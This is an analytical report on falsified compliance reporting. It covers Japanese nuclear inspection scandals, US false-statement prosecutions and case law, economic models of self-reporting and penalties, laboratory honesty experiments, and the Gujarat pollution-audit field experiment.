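Japan's best-known case led to no prosecutions. In August 2002 the government disclosed that Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had concealed cracks and falsified inspection records at three nuclear plants, in up to 29 instances going back to the 1980s. An inspector who had worked for General Electric, TEPCO's contractor, had reported the falsification two years earlier. TEPCO's president and chairman resigned, and by April 2003 the company had shut all 17 of its reactors for checks.

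Japanese rules at the time set no standard for how large a crack could safely be in a working reactor. Operators were in effect expected to keep old components as good as new, so reporting even a harmless crack could mean a long and expensive shutdown. Japan later raised the penalties for false reports. It also introduced standards for assessing cracks, which reduced what operators could gain by lying, something higher penalties could not do.

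South Korea and Japan responded differently partly because the companies benefited financially in different ways. The South Korean suppliers, like the Florida trial clinics, deceived a paying customer, so prosecutors could charge ordinary fraud as well as bribery. TEPCO falsified records about its own equipment, and mainly avoided repair costs and lost electricity sales.

In a newer Japanese case, Chubu Electric Power disclosed in January 2026 that it might have chosen earthquake data improperly in its application to restart two reactors at Hamaoka, on a coast exposed to very large earthquakes. The company had told the Nuclear Regulation Authority that it calculated 20 possible ground motions and used the one closest to their average. In fact, it had sometimes picked the motion it wanted first, then assembled the other 19 so that its choice was closest to the average. The company's account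 of how it chose the motion was therefore false, even if each calculation was genuine.

A whistleblower had tipped off the authority in 2025. After the disclosure, the authority suspended the safety review and sent inspectors to Chubu's headquarters, while the company appointed outside lawyers to investigate. These early steps were administrative, like the response to TEPCO, and put the restart at risk.

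### Lies and breaches among proven cases

The NRC's annual report for 2020 breaks down wrongdoing that investigators proved but prosecutors mostly did not charge. Environmental researchers lack such figures. The breakdown covers investigations that the office both opened and closed between fiscal years 2015 and 2019.

| Type of allegation | Investigations closed | Substantiated |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of licence conditions or the Atomic Energy Act | 128 | 60 (47%) |
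| False, incomplete or inaccurate information | 98 | 50 (51%) |
| Retaliation against people who raised safety concerns | 159 | 5 (3%) |

All four of the NRC's cases in the earlier table were about false information, although falsification made up 43% of the substantiated cases and breaches made up 52%. If prosecutors picked cases without regard to type, the chance of this would be about 4%. This suggests that prosecutors may favor falsification cases, though some of the four fall outside those five years and the NRC chose which ones to describe. The categories also overlap, as the skipped fire rounds at Waterford show.

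Together with Shuttleworth's account, these figures support the narrow claim that nuclear cases reaching a criminal court are usually about a lie, and that lying probably makes prosecution more likely. They also show that prosecution is still rare. Investigators substantiated 50 cases of falsification in five years, and most of the people responsible faced at worst a notice, a ban or the loss of their job.

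## Why prosecutors charge the lie: proof, blame and pretext

Where prosecutors do seem to favour cases about lies, as in nuclear law, lawyers usually say either that a lie is easier to prove than the breach it hides, or that someone who lies to a regulator is more clearly guilty than someone who merely exceeds a limit. If ease of proof matters most, prosecutors should charge the lie mainly when they can't prove the breach. If guilt matters most, a lie should make prosecutors more likely to bring a case even when they charge the breach.

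### What prosecutors have to prove

Suppose a permit limits the ammonia in a plant's discharge to a monthly average of 10 milligrams per litre. In March the true average is 14, and the operator reports 8. The table compares the two main charges under the Clean Water Act.

| Issue | Knowing permit violation | False report |
|---|---|---|
| The event | The plant discharged ammonia into water that the Act protects, and the March average exceeded 10 | The report gave the average as 8, and that was untrue |
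| Sampling | Enough valid samples, from the right place and by the right method, to establish the average | The plant's real results, or proof that nobody took the samples |
| Causation | The defendant caused the discharge or was responsible for it | The defendant wrote, ordered or signed the figure |
| Technical limits | How the limit applied that month, and whether any exemption covered the excess | Usually only how to calculate the figure |
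| Knowledge | The defendant knew what the plant was discharging | The defendant knew the figure was false |
| Materiality | No such requirement | The figure could have influenced the regulator |

If the laboratory's real results survive, the false report is only slightly easier to prove than the discharge violation, because the same record shows that the average was above 10 and that it wasn't 8. The false report is much easier to prove if the operator never took the samples. Prosecutors can then prove the lie from an empty logbook or a technician's testimony, but they may be unable to prove how much ammonia went into the river.

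Exemptions can also complicate a charge for the discharge itself. EPA's permit rules excuse some discharges over the permit limit if they were caused by an "upset", an exceptional event beyond the operator's reasonable control. The operator must notify the regulator within 24 hours to use this defence, so an operator who hid the discharge has usually lost it.

Knowledge is easier to prove than it sounds. In a water case, Uhlmann explains, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew about the discharge, but not that the defendant knew the Act required a permit. In *United States v. Weitzenhoff* (1993), a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of two managers of a Hawaii sewage plant without proof that they knew their sludge discharges violated the permit. An unforeseen mechanical failure would not be a knowing violation, and Uhlmann expects such a case to stay civil or administrative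 unless the company fails to report it promptly and accurately.

The required mental state is harder to prove under section 1001, the general false-statement offence, because the defendant must have acted "willfully". Since 2014 the Justice Department has accepted that this means knowing that the statement was unlawful. A polluter's ignorance of the law can therefore be a defence to a section 1001 charge, though not to the discharge charge. The warning printed on the discharge report makes that defence difficult for whoever signs it.

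The alleged lie can also be the weaker part of a case. *Criminal Negligence Prosecutions Under the Federal Clean Water Act* (Solow and Sarachan, 2002) describes the prosecution of Edward Hanousek, who supervised a railway construction project. A contractor on the project ruptured an oil pipeline while Hanousek was away, and the government mainly argued that he then hid the size of the spill. The jury acquitted him of obstruction and destroying evidence but convicted him of a negligent discharge, which required proof only that he had failed to take ordinary care.

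### Materiality, state agencies and falsified records

In *United States v. Gaudin* (1995), a man stood trial under section 1001 for false statements on federal loan documents. The trial judge told the jury that the statements were material. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the jury had to decide materiality, because it is an element of the offence. A statement is material if it has a natural tendency to influence the decision-maker, or is capable of doing so. Prosecutors therefore don't have to show that an official read the report or believed it.

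Reporting 8 instead of 14 easily meets that test because it hides a violation. Reporting 5 when the true average was 7 is a less clear case because both figures are legal. Prosecutors could still point out that regulators use reported discharges to decide how much pollution to permit in future.

Most water-permit holders report to a state agency, but section 1001 covers only matters within federal jurisdiction. In *United States v. Wright* (1993), an Oklahoma operator had filed false figures for the turbidity (cloudiness) of drinking water with the state health department. He argued that the state, not EPA, was in charge of enforcement. The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit upheld the prosecution because EPA still oversaw the state's programme and could enforce the law itself. In *United States v. White* (2001), another appeals court reached the same conclusion about turbidity reports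 in Kentucky.

*Yates v. United States* (2015) limited section 1519, the falsified-records offence with the 20-year maximum. John Yates, a fishing captain, had his crew throw undersized grouper overboard after an officer had measured the fish. Prosecutors charged him with destroying a "tangible object". The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four, because the phrase covers only objects used to record or preserve information.

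After *Yates*, the statute still fully covers false entries in reports and logs, and probably covers a monitor that stores its readings, but it probably doesn't cover a bottle of river water or a bag of soil. In a case like Hunters Point, where supervisors had clean soil substituted for the soil they were supposed to test, prosecutors now need to rely on the forms that described the samples rather than on the soil itself.

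### How far *Thompson* extends

Patrick Thompson took out three successive loans from one bank, for $110,000, $20,000 and $89,000. After the bank failed, he received an invoice for $269,120.58, including interest. He disputed it and told the government's loan servicer that he had borrowed $110,000. That was true of the first loan, but it left out the other two. A jury convicted him under section 1014 of Title 18, which covers false statements meant to influence certain financial bodies.

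The lower courts upheld the conviction without deciding whether Thompson's statement was false, because they thought a misleading statement was enough to convict. Federal appeals courts had disagreed about this for years. Courthouse News reported that Thompson, in his petition, counted three circuits that required a false statement and four that did not.

In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that section 1014 does not cover statements that are misleading but true. The section uses the word "false" but not "misleading", while many other statutes use both. One example of a true but misleading statement, raised at argument, was a surgeon who tells a patient that he has performed an operation a hundred times, without adding that 99 of those patients died.

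The ruling is narrower than that example suggests, because a court still has to read a statement in context. Thompson conceded that his answer would have been false if someone had asked whether he had borrowed $269,000. In a separate opinion, Justice Alito described a child who has eaten all twelve cookies and, when asked, says "I ate three." The words are literally true, but in context the child is claiming to have eaten only three. The Court sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether a reasonable jury could have found Thompson's statements false. Justice Jackson thought there was little left to do but affirm the conviction. Thompson's own lawyer had admitted that one of the charged statements, that the money was for home improvement, was false.

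*Thompson v. United States* (2026), a law-school note on the case, approves of the result but warns that lower courts may now focus too much on literal wording and too little on context. That could make convictions under section 1014 extremely difficult.

*Thompson* is binding only on section 1014. Its reasoning would apply most easily to the Clean Water Act's reporting offence, which covers a "false material statement" and does not mention omissions or misleading statements. It would apply less easily to the Clean Air Act and the hazardous-waste statute, which both make it a crime to omit material information.

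Even under the Clean Water Act, most half-truths on a discharge monitoring report would count as false statements. If an operator takes ten samples but reports the average of only the best four as the monthly average, that figure is false, not merely misleading, because EPA's rules require the operator to include every result obtained by an approved method. The signer also certifies that the information is "complete", so leaving out results makes the certification false even if every figure in the report is accurate.

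Section 1001 has three clauses, and *Thompson* affects them differently. The second covers a "materially false, fictitious, or fraudulent" statement. Prosecutors can argue that "fraudulent" must add something to "false", and so covers a true statement made to deceive. But even before *Thompson*, courts had often accepted literal truth as a defence. In *Can Misleading but True Statements Be Prosecuted as Criminally False Statements* (Federal Tax Crimes, 2025), the lawyer Jack Townsend cites a 1996 case in which an appeals court refused to uphold a section 1001 conviction for a statement that was true on its face. Other courts have limited the defence to undisputedly true statements. Townsend suspects that *Thompson* makes the defence "at least marginally more palatable".

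The first clause, on concealment, covers anyone who hides a material fact "by any trick, scheme, or device". It doesn't require a false statement, so *Thompson*'s definition of "false" has little bearing on it. But the defendant must have had a legal duty to disclose the fact. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), an appeals court threw out the concealment convictions of a federal official who had asked for ethics advice without giving all the facts, because no law had required him to disclose them. A licence holder usually has such a duty, under the permit or the regulator's rules. The third clause covers false documents and is worded much like the second.

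No appeals court appears to have ruled yet on whether *Thompson* changes section 1001. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Misleading But Not False* (2025) predicts that the effects of *Thompson* "could ripple across federal prosecutions". Even so, prosecutors can still use section 1001's concealment clause to charge many misleading statements.

### Weak evidence and declined cases

The cases prosecutors decline provide the best support for the proof explanation. TRAC's *Criminal Prosecutions Referred by EPA in Long-Term Decline* reports that federal prosecutors acted on 80 EPA referrals in the first seven months of fiscal year 2021. They closed about six in ten without charges, and nearly eight in ten when the suspect was a business. They declined half of these cases for insufficient evidence, another 23% because they thought an alternative to federal prosecution was appropriate, and six because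 of other priorities.

These figures show that environmental prosecutors often lack evidence, so a charge that is easier to prove should appeal to them. But half of the refusals is only about 24 cases, and TRAC doesn't separate referrals about lies from referrals about pollution, so the missing evidence in some of those cases may have been evidence of a lie. A much lower refusal rate for false-report referrals than for pollution referrals would be good evidence for the proof explanation, but nobody seems to have published those rates.

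However, prosecutors have rarely charged negligence, even though since 1987 they have been able to charge a negligent discharge as a misdemeanour without proving that anyone knew about it or lied. Solow and Sarachan, both former heads of the Justice Department's Environmental Crimes Section, counted 86 such cases among 1,350 federal environmental prosecutions from 1987 to 1997, or about 6%. They extended the negligence count to 2000 and found 117 cases, about 45% of which also included convictions for knowing conduct.

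So prosecutors had a charge for the breach itself that was easier to prove, but they seldom used it alone. The comparison is imperfect because a negligence conviction carries at most a year in prison per count, and a prosecutor may prefer a harder case with a longer sentence. Still, ease of proof can't have been the only consideration. Solow and Sarachan found that when prosecutors did charge negligence, the case usually involved very serious harm, a plea bargain or additional, more serious charges. In one case, a manufacturer released more than 1.5 million gallons of industrial wastewater, killing over 100 tons of fish along 40 miles of an Indiana river.

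### Lying as evidence of guilt

Uhlmann argues that lying does more than anything else to turn a civil or administrative violation into a criminal case. He describes environmental law as largely an honour system. Unlike an honest report of an excess, a false report hides the violation and leaves regulators with the wrong figures for overall pollution when they decide what else to permit.

Evidence of a lie also counters the usual complaint about environmental crime, that the rules are so complicated people break them without knowing. A manager who falsifies a figure probably knew that the true one was a problem. Uhlmann adds that prosecutors look for cases with jury appeal. They worry that a jury will acquit someone who has technically broken the law but doesn't seem to have done anything wrong, and a forged logbook removes much of that worry.

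EPA has adopted a similar view as policy. In a 1994 memo, Earl Devaney, then head of its criminal enforcement office, told staff to choose cases based on environmental harm and culpable conduct. His examples of culpable conduct included concealment, falsification, repeated violations and operating without a permit. In Uhlmann's experience, deception is likely to lead to a criminal referral, which would mean that lying affects a case before any prosecutor weighs the evidence.

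The water cases fit this explanation better than the proof explanation. Prosecutors charged nearly all of Uhlmann's water defendants with a discharge violation, including many who had deceived someone but were not charged with it, so they evidently thought they could prove the discharge. In many of these cases, prosecutors probably decided that the discharge deserved a criminal charge partly because the defendant had lied.

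Deception is also evidence of what someone knew. A hidden pipe shows that its owner knew about the discharge, and a doctored report shows that its author knew the real figure. A lie can therefore make the pollution charge easier to prove even if prosecutors never charge the lie. Uhlmann's data can't separate this effect from the effect of guilt. He also couldn't compare the prosecuted cases with unprosecuted ones, because declined cases are not public and most civil settlements don't record whether anyone lied.

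### Lies as a substitute charge

In 1931 federal prosecutors convicted Al Capone of tax offences because they could not easily prove his bootlegging and murders. Richman and Stuntz (2005), in *Al Capone's Revenge*, call this a pretextual prosecution, in which the government suspects someone of one crime and charges a lesser, unrelated one. They think it is usually fair to the defendant, who did commit the lesser crime, but object that it harms everyone else.

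Voters learn from a criminal conviction what happened and whether investigators are doing their jobs, and other potential offenders learn what to avoid. Richman and Stuntz argue that a substitute charge obscures both kinds of information. The lesson of the Capone case for other gangsters was to stay out of the newspapers and at least pretend to pay their taxes. Individual prosecutors have little reason to care, because they get the credit for the conviction, while the loss of public trust builds slowly and affects the whole justice system.

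Richman and Stuntz consider this mainly a federal problem. A local prosecutor who neglected murders and robberies would lose the next election, but federal prosecutors have more freedom to choose their cases. Nearly all the environmental, drug and nuclear cases that researchers have counted are federal.

The argument fits false reports only partly. A report that hides a discharge is related to the discharge, and the charge may not be a lesser one, since section 1001 carries a longer maximum sentence than a knowing water violation. The indictment will often describe the pollution as well. In a system of self-reporting, a warning not to falsify reports is also useful in itself, because regulators need honest reports to find breaches.

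Still, charging only the lie can obscure part of the message. Herbert Corn, the treatment-plant superintendent in Indiana, was convicted only of false statements, although his reports had hidden violations of the Act. Someone who knew only the charges would not know how much pollution went into the water or whether anyone had stopped it. Announcing a civil penalty for the discharge at the same time would solve most of this problem.

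### Whether easy charges invite abuse

Critics of section 1001 worry instead that prosecutors can use it to create a crime where they could not prove one. In *Brogan v. United States* (1998), federal agents visited a union official at home and asked whether he had taken money from a company. They already had records showing that he had. He answered "no". The Supreme Court upheld his conviction for that false answer, but Justice Ginsburg warned that the statute gave prosecutors extraordinary power to "manufacture crimes".

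The businesswoman Martha Stewart's conviction in 2004 provoked similar complaints. Investigators had suspected her of insider trading, but the jury convicted her of lying to them and obstructing justice. Richman and Stuntz quote a columnist who called her treatment "Kafkaesque". They also cite an older argument by the law professor Monroe Freedman that a determined prosecutor could find something to charge almost anyone with.

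Richman and Stuntz accept that prosecutors might replace a real crime with an "easily proved fake" one, but think the danger is limited because a person investigators already suspect of a serious crime is less likely to be wholly innocent, and because juries tend to reject trivial charges. They think lawmakers should deal with abuse by defining crimes and sentences more carefully, not by policing prosecutors' motives.

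Juries can reject only charges that go to trial, however, and most defendants plead guilty. Pleas resolved 104 of the 117 negligence cases that Solow and Sarachan studied. Richman and Stuntz recognise the risk that a defendant who faces a possible twenty-year sentence may plead guilty to a minor lie that a jury would have ignored.

The critics' case is much weaker for licence reports than for interviews. The union official had a few seconds to answer a question that the agents had chosen in advance. A plant manager has weeks to check a discharge report, knows beforehand what it must cover, and signs below a warning about prison. Prosecutors could still treat an honest mistake among hundreds of figures as a lie, but the requirements of knowledge and materiality should prevent most such cases.

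### The 2025 executive order on regulatory crimes

The May 2025 executive order *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations* declares criminal enforcement of regulations in general "disfavored" and directs agencies to consider civil enforcement instead for strict-liability offences. Each agency must also publish a list of its regulations that carry criminal penalties and the mental state each one requires.

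The order favours charges that require proof of intent, and it goes further than most environmental statutes by prioritising people who knew they were breaking the law. That is close to the "willfully" standard in section 1001, whereas prosecutors under the Clean Water Act don't have to show that a polluter knew the discharge was illegal. A falsified report is some of the best evidence of that knowledge, so the order probably makes cases involving lies more attractive than cases involving pollution alone.

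The order's definitions have the same effect. The order covers regulations that carry criminal penalties, but section 1001 is a statute, so a prosecutor who charges a false report under Title 18 is arguably outside the order, while one who charges a breach of an agency's rules is within it. Under the order, agencies deciding whether to refer a case should also consider whether the suspect held a licence in the industry concerned. This makes a licensed operator more likely to be referred than a member of the public who breaks the same rule.

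The order could also discourage some reporting cases. It describes prosecution as most appropriate when the offender caused or risked substantial public harm, and a false figure that hid no excess discharge may not meet that description. The order does not amend any offence, so a later president could revoke it without Congress. There seems to be no published count of charges since May 2025 that would show whether lies now make up a larger share. As a counterexample, the Justice Department decided in January 2026 to stop charging people who tamper with the diagnostic systems of diesel trucks, even though that offence already required proof of knowledge.

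## Economic models and laboratory experiments on honest reporting

Economists model a firm that has broken its permit as comparing the cost of admitting the breach in its next report with the expected cost of hiding it. Laboratory experiments show how closely people follow that comparison when lying would earn them more money.

### When an honest report costs less

Suppose a plant has exceeded its ammonia limit and its monthly report is due. If the plant admits the breach, it pays a penalty f. If it reports a legal figure instead, the regulator catches the lie with probability p, and the plant then pays a total penalty F for the breach and the lie. Lying costs pF on average, so a firm that cares only about average cost reports honestly when f is no more than pF. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) built their model around this condition in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*.

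If f is $100,000 and p is 5%, F has to be at least $2 million. Suppose lawmakers then double f to $200,000 to deter pollution but leave F at $2 million. Lying still costs $100,000 on average, so every firm that would have confessed now has a reason to lie. To restore honest reporting, lawmakers would have to raise F to $4 million, or the regulator would have to catch 10% of liars.

Both amounts include more than fines. An admission can lead to repairs or a shutdown, so TEPCO had a reason to hide even harmless cracks in its reactors. The probability p is the chance that an inspector both visits the plant and finds the lie. If inspectors visit 5% of plants and miss 40% of the lies there, p is 3%, and F has to be about $3.3 million. A firm that dislikes risk would be honest at a somewhat lower F.

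Firms can also spend money to lower p, for example on software that alters results without leaving a trace. Cutting p from 5% to 2.5% saves a firm that lies $50,000 on average when F is $2 million, and $100,000 when F is $4 million. A higher penalty therefore makes concealment more valuable to firms that still intend to lie.

### Whether to comply at all

A firm can avoid both payments by complying, and will do so if compliance costs less than the lower of f and pF. The table keeps p at 5% and F at $2 million.

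| Cost of admitting a breach (f) | Average cost of lying (pF) | Do violators report? | Firms comply if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $100,000 | Yes | $50,000 |
| $100,000 | $100,000 | Yes | $100,000 |
| $200,000 | $100,000 | No | $100,000 |

Doubling f from $100,000 ends honest reporting without preventing any breaches. Halving it preserves honest reporting, but some firms that used to comply will find it cheaper to break the rule and confess. Kaplow and Shavell therefore set f equal to pF and assume that a firm with nothing to gain either way tells the truth. A real regulator can't measure p precisely enough to do this, so it would need to set f slightly below pF and accept some extra breaches.

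Self-reporting saves inspections in this model. Suppose 700 of 1,000 firms can comply for less than $100,000 and the other 300 can't. Without self-reporting, a regulator that inspects 5% of firms makes 50 inspections. With self-reporting, the 300 violators confess and pay, so the regulator inspects 5% of the remaining 700, or 35 firms. The same 700 firms comply either way. Violators who dislike risk are also better off with self-reporting, because they pay a known amount.

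Every firm that the regulator still inspects has told the truth, so inspectors never find a lie. They have to keep inspecting because otherwise firms would gain by lying. A clean inspection record is therefore a poor reason to cut inspections. If the NRC's 38% cut in baseline hours lowered p by the same proportion, F would have to rise by about 61% to keep reactor operators equally honest.

In Kaplow and Shavell's model with several kinds of breach, the regulator is most likely to inspect firms that report no breach and less likely to inspect those that admit a minor one. It never inspects firms that admit the worst breach, because they can't be hiding anything more serious.

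The savings can disappear if processing reports and collecting fines is expensive. At a 5% inspection rate, each confession saves the regulator a twentieth of an inspection, or $500 if an inspection costs $10,000. In that case, self-reporting saves money only if collecting each payment costs less than about $526. Self-reporting may also save nothing where an officer has to be present anyway, as when police watch a road.

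Arun Malik, in a 1993 model, assumed that penalties are costly to impose and that inspections are sometimes wrong. Heyes (2000) reports in *Implementing Environmental Regulation* that Malik found self-reporting lets the regulator audit firms less often but requires it to punish them more often. In the example of 1,000 firms, the regulator collects penalties from 300 violators instead of the 15 it would have caught. Whether self-reporting is worthwhile depends on the relative cost of audits and penalties, the accuracy of the audits, and how much pollution control the regulator wants.

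In 1999 Robert Innes added clean-up to the model, allowing firms to limit the damage after an accident. Without self-reporting, a firm cleans up only if the regulator audits it, whereas with self-reporting it always does. If the 300 violators in the example all had leaking tanks, self-reporting would lead them to clean up all 300 leaks instead of about 15. When pollution continues until someone stops it, the additional clean-up could matter far more than the cost of a few inspections.

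### How a lower fine can raise compliance

Many firms comply with pollution limits although the penalties they face are small. Heyes cites figures from Connecticut, where officials recorded 800 violations in an average year but imposed penalties averaging $221 in only 21 cases. *Truth or Consequences?* (Livernois and McKenna 1996; journal version 1999) tries to explain this by adding two features to the standard model. In its model, firms must report whether they comply, and the regulator can force a firm that admits a breach to correct it.

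With those additions, Livernois and McKenna found that lower fines for noncompliance can produce more compliance. The cheapest way to hold total pollution to a given level was to set the fine for the breach itself at zero. A firm that reports a breach already has to pay for the repair, and a fine on top of that gives it more reason to stay silent.

A simplified case shows the reversal. It needs these assumptions:

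- Pollution controls break down by accident at 1,000 plants, and repair costs range evenly from zero to $200,000.
- A plant that reports the breakdown pays f and has to make the repair.
- A plant that hides the breakdown leaves the controls off. The regulator catches 5% of these plants and makes them repair the controls, at a total cost to each plant of $2 million.
- A quiet repair doesn't protect a plant, because an audit would still uncover the false report.

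Hiding the breakdown costs $100,000 on average, so a plant reports it only if f and the repair together cost no more than that.

| Fine for an admitted breach | Plants that report and repair | Plants that hide the breakdown | Hidden breakdowns caught and repaired | Total repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 500 | 500 | 25 | 525 |
| $60,000 | 200 | 800 | 40 | 240 |
| $100,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |

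Raising the fine from zero to $100,000 cuts the number of working plants from 525 to 50. The reversal depends on F staying at $2 million. If lawmakers double F to $4 million, 500 plants will report even with the $100,000 fine.

The other assumptions matter too. Real breakdowns result partly from poor maintenance, and without a fine, a plant has less reason to prevent them. A plant could also switch off its controls deliberately, save money until the report was due, and then confess without being fined. And if a quiet repair would remove the evidence, every plant that could make the repair for less than $100,000 would do so and say nothing, whatever the fine. The model therefore supports leniency towards firms that promptly admit accidents better than it supports abolishing fines.

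Heyes applies the same reasoning to oil spills. If the penalty for a spill is too heavy, a tanker captain may keep quiet and hope nobody traces the oil, which delays the clean-up.

The high compliance has other possible explanations. Regulators may watch recent violators more closely, so a firm complies partly to regain lenient treatment. Some firms may also just be honest. Heyes notes that in statistical estimates of reporting, enforcement typically doesn't explain all the reports.

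### Prison and the employee who signs

The honesty condition may require a larger penalty F than a company can pay. A firm with $1 million in assets can pay no more than that, so at a 5% risk of detection, lying costs it at most $50,000 on average. It has no financial reason to admit a breach if doing so would cost more than that. Heyes describes research on large American companies that put their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with few assets, which lowers the limit. For a rich company, the statute is more likely to set the limit. At the same 5% risk, the Clean Water Act's $10,000 fine for a false statement adds only $500 to the average cost of lying.

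Prison can raise F past these limits. Kaplow and Shavell show that threatening prison for false reports lets the regulator keep reporting equally honest with fewer inspections. In their basic model, the threat costs society nothing because every violator confesses and nobody goes to prison.

Real people do lie and go to prison. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that this may be because the discount for confessing is too small, because some people underestimate the risk, and because others know their own chances of detection are low. They also consider a version of the model in which inspectors sometimes find a breach that never happened. In that version, all the guilty confess, so the regulator punishes only innocent people for lying. This is a serious objection to very long sentences based on unreliable tests.

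A company can't go to prison, so the threat of prison works only on the people who prepare and sign its reports. Suppose that admitting a breach would cost a plant manager a $30,000 bonus. If the risk of detection is 5%, the manager has a reason to be honest only if the personal penalty for lying is at least as bad as losing $600,000. A fine on the company doesn't change this calculation unless the company can pass it on to the manager. A prison sentence and a criminal record might deter the manager even if losing the job would not.

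Owners who want an honest report may also not get one, because a technician can save effort by skipping a test and inventing the result. Heyes points out that penalising shareholders is useful only if they can control what employees do, and that it can be better to penalise the employee directly. The company can't serve an employee's prison sentence, but it can pay the employee extra for risking one. If a lie would save the company $1 million, the company can afford to offer the manager much more than the lost bonus.

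The threat of prison for a breach can discourage the honest reporting that the threat of prison for lying encourages. A manager who expects to be imprisoned for what an honest report reveals has much more to lose by filing one, so confessing has to remain clearly safer than lying.

### Friesen and Gangadharan's experiment

These models are hard to test on real firms because researchers rarely know how many breaches went unreported, whereas in a laboratory they know about every breach. Friesen and Gangadharan (2012) recruited 115 people at the University of Queensland for the experiment in *Designing Self-Reporting Regimes to Encourage Truth Telling*. Of these, 90% were undergraduates and about 60% were studying business or economics.

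Each participant ran an imaginary business for 30 rounds. In every round they chose the probability of an accident, from 20% to 100%, and earned more by taking less care. A computer then determined whether an accident happened and whether an inspector came, with a 50% chance of inspection. An accident that the inspector found cost $15. In the last 20 rounds, participants could report an accident and pay $12.

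The researchers set the fines so that lying paid, to see whether anyone would be honest at a loss. Hiding an accident cost $7.50 on average, $4.50 less than reporting it, so all but the most cautious participants had a financial reason never to report. The experiment therefore can't show whether honesty jumps when the fine for reporting (f) falls below the expected fine for hiding (pF).

Reporting was voluntary for about half the participants. After an accident, the computer asked them whether they wanted to report it. The others had to file a report every round, so they could hide an accident only by choosing the statement "I did not have an accident". Both groups faced the same fines and inspections, so the standard model predicts that they would behave the same way.

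Participants reported 15% of their accidents, and 47% of participants never reported one. Only five people reported every accident, all in the compulsory group. That group reported 20% of its accidents, and the voluntary group reported 10%. A simple comparison of the two groups is not quite conclusive, since a difference that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. Regressions on individual accidents put the gap at 8 to 10 percentage points and make chance a less likely explanation.

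The model correctly predicted most decisions, but some people gave up money to avoid lying, and more did so when keeping it required an outright lie. This gives some support for making firms file a signed report every month instead of asking them to volunteer their breaches. The effect may wear off, though, since reporting fell by about a third of a percentage point each round, or roughly seven points over 20 rounds.

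Before the main task, participants had solved number puzzles and paid themselves from an envelope of coins, with no apparent way to be caught cheating. The third who took more than they had earned later reported 5% of accidents when reporting was voluntary and 18% when it was compulsory. Among those who had taken the right amount, the difference was smaller and could easily have been chance. If this holds outside the laboratory, compulsory reporting has the most effect on people who are willing to cheat, who should worry a regulator most.

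Participants also took less care once they could report. They chose a 100% chance of an accident in 33% of the rounds with reporting, compared with 23% of the earlier rounds, although they had no financial reason to be less careful. But the reporting rounds always came last, so boredom or practice may explain the change.

### Later experiments

More recent experiments have changed how the regulator chooses whom to audit, or what it tells people about fines. Goeschl, Oestreich and Soldà (2021), in *Competitive vs. Random Audit Mechanisms in Environmental Regulation*, compared random audits with a competition in which a firm's chance of being audited depends on how its report compares with those of other firms. The 131 participants reported more truthfully under the competition, probably because a suspiciously low figure makes the liar more likely to be audited. A regulator could therefore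 get more honesty from a limited number of audits. The method needs comparable firms, which are easier to find among sewage works than in an industry of three or four companies.

*Deterrence Effects of Enforcement Schemes*, a 2021 experiment on lying, varied what people knew about the possible fines. It found that telling people only the minimum fine deterred lying better than giving them full information. People respond to the fine they imagine, and not knowing the maximum seems to have made them imagine a larger one.

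Another option is to pay people for verified honesty, so that those who lie give up the payment. Henderson (2024), in *Auditing with Rewards for Honesty and Punishments for Cheating*, tested rewards in an online experiment. A small chance of a large reward reduced cheating when Henderson combined it with punishment, but small rewards had no effect or increased cheating. The basic model can't easily explain that increase.

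Most of these experiments study a single liar, but a false discharge report often involves several people. *Ordered Leniency* (Landeo and Spier, 2018) studied groups whose members had caused harm together and could get lower penalties by reporting before the others. Participants raced to report. A prosecutor who offers a deal to the first technician to come forward relies on the same effect, which makes a shared lie riskier than one person's lie.

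### What students playing for small sums can show

Comparisons between groups are the strongest part of this evidence. Friesen and Gangadharan randomly assigned people to voluntary or compulsory reporting, so the difference in honesty probably comes from the form of the question rather than from who was in each group. There is no obvious reason why only students would find it harder to lie outright than to stay silent.

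The levels of honesty are much less informative. Participants earned about 43 Australian dollars on average, and the researchers paid them for only one of the 30 rounds, chosen at random, so the $4.50 gain from hiding an accident had an expected value of about 15 cents. A plant manager may have a job and a bonus at stake, and colleagues who expect a clean report, and could be more or less honest than a student playing for small sums.

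The experiments also can't reproduce the penalties that matter most. Researchers can't imprison anyone, and Friesen and Gangadharan had to keep fines low enough that nobody went bankrupt. They used a 50% chance of inspection and a fine of $15, whereas the law often relies on a small chance of a very large penalty. People may judge a 5% risk of prison quite differently from a 50% risk of a $15 fine, even if the model treats both as p times F.

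## Field studies of falsification that was never prosecuted

Researchers need one of two things to estimate how often firms falsify data: a second measurement that the firm could not influence, or a pattern in the reported numbers that honest measurement would rarely produce. Studies of both kinds have found more false or doubtful data than prosecutions alone would suggest, though the strongest results come from India and China rather than the United States.

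### The Gujarat audit experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant chooses and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year, samples the air and water, and sends the results to the plant and the state regulator. An auditor who files false reports can lose certification, but the regulator did little to check the reports. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

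The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the usual system and moved the other 233, chosen at random, to a new one with these changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not pick another.
- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a fee from the plant.
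- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely the readings matched the repeat tests. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants audited under the usual system, without telling the auditors that this might happen. The auditors had reported particulates (fine solid matter in boiler smoke) above the legal limit at only 7% of these plants. The repeat readings were above the limit at 59%. The auditors had reported 73% of their readings as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but only 19% of the repeat readings were in that range.

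The repeat tests also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who only wanted to hide violations would have no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier, so some auditors probably wrote down a passing number without measuring anything.

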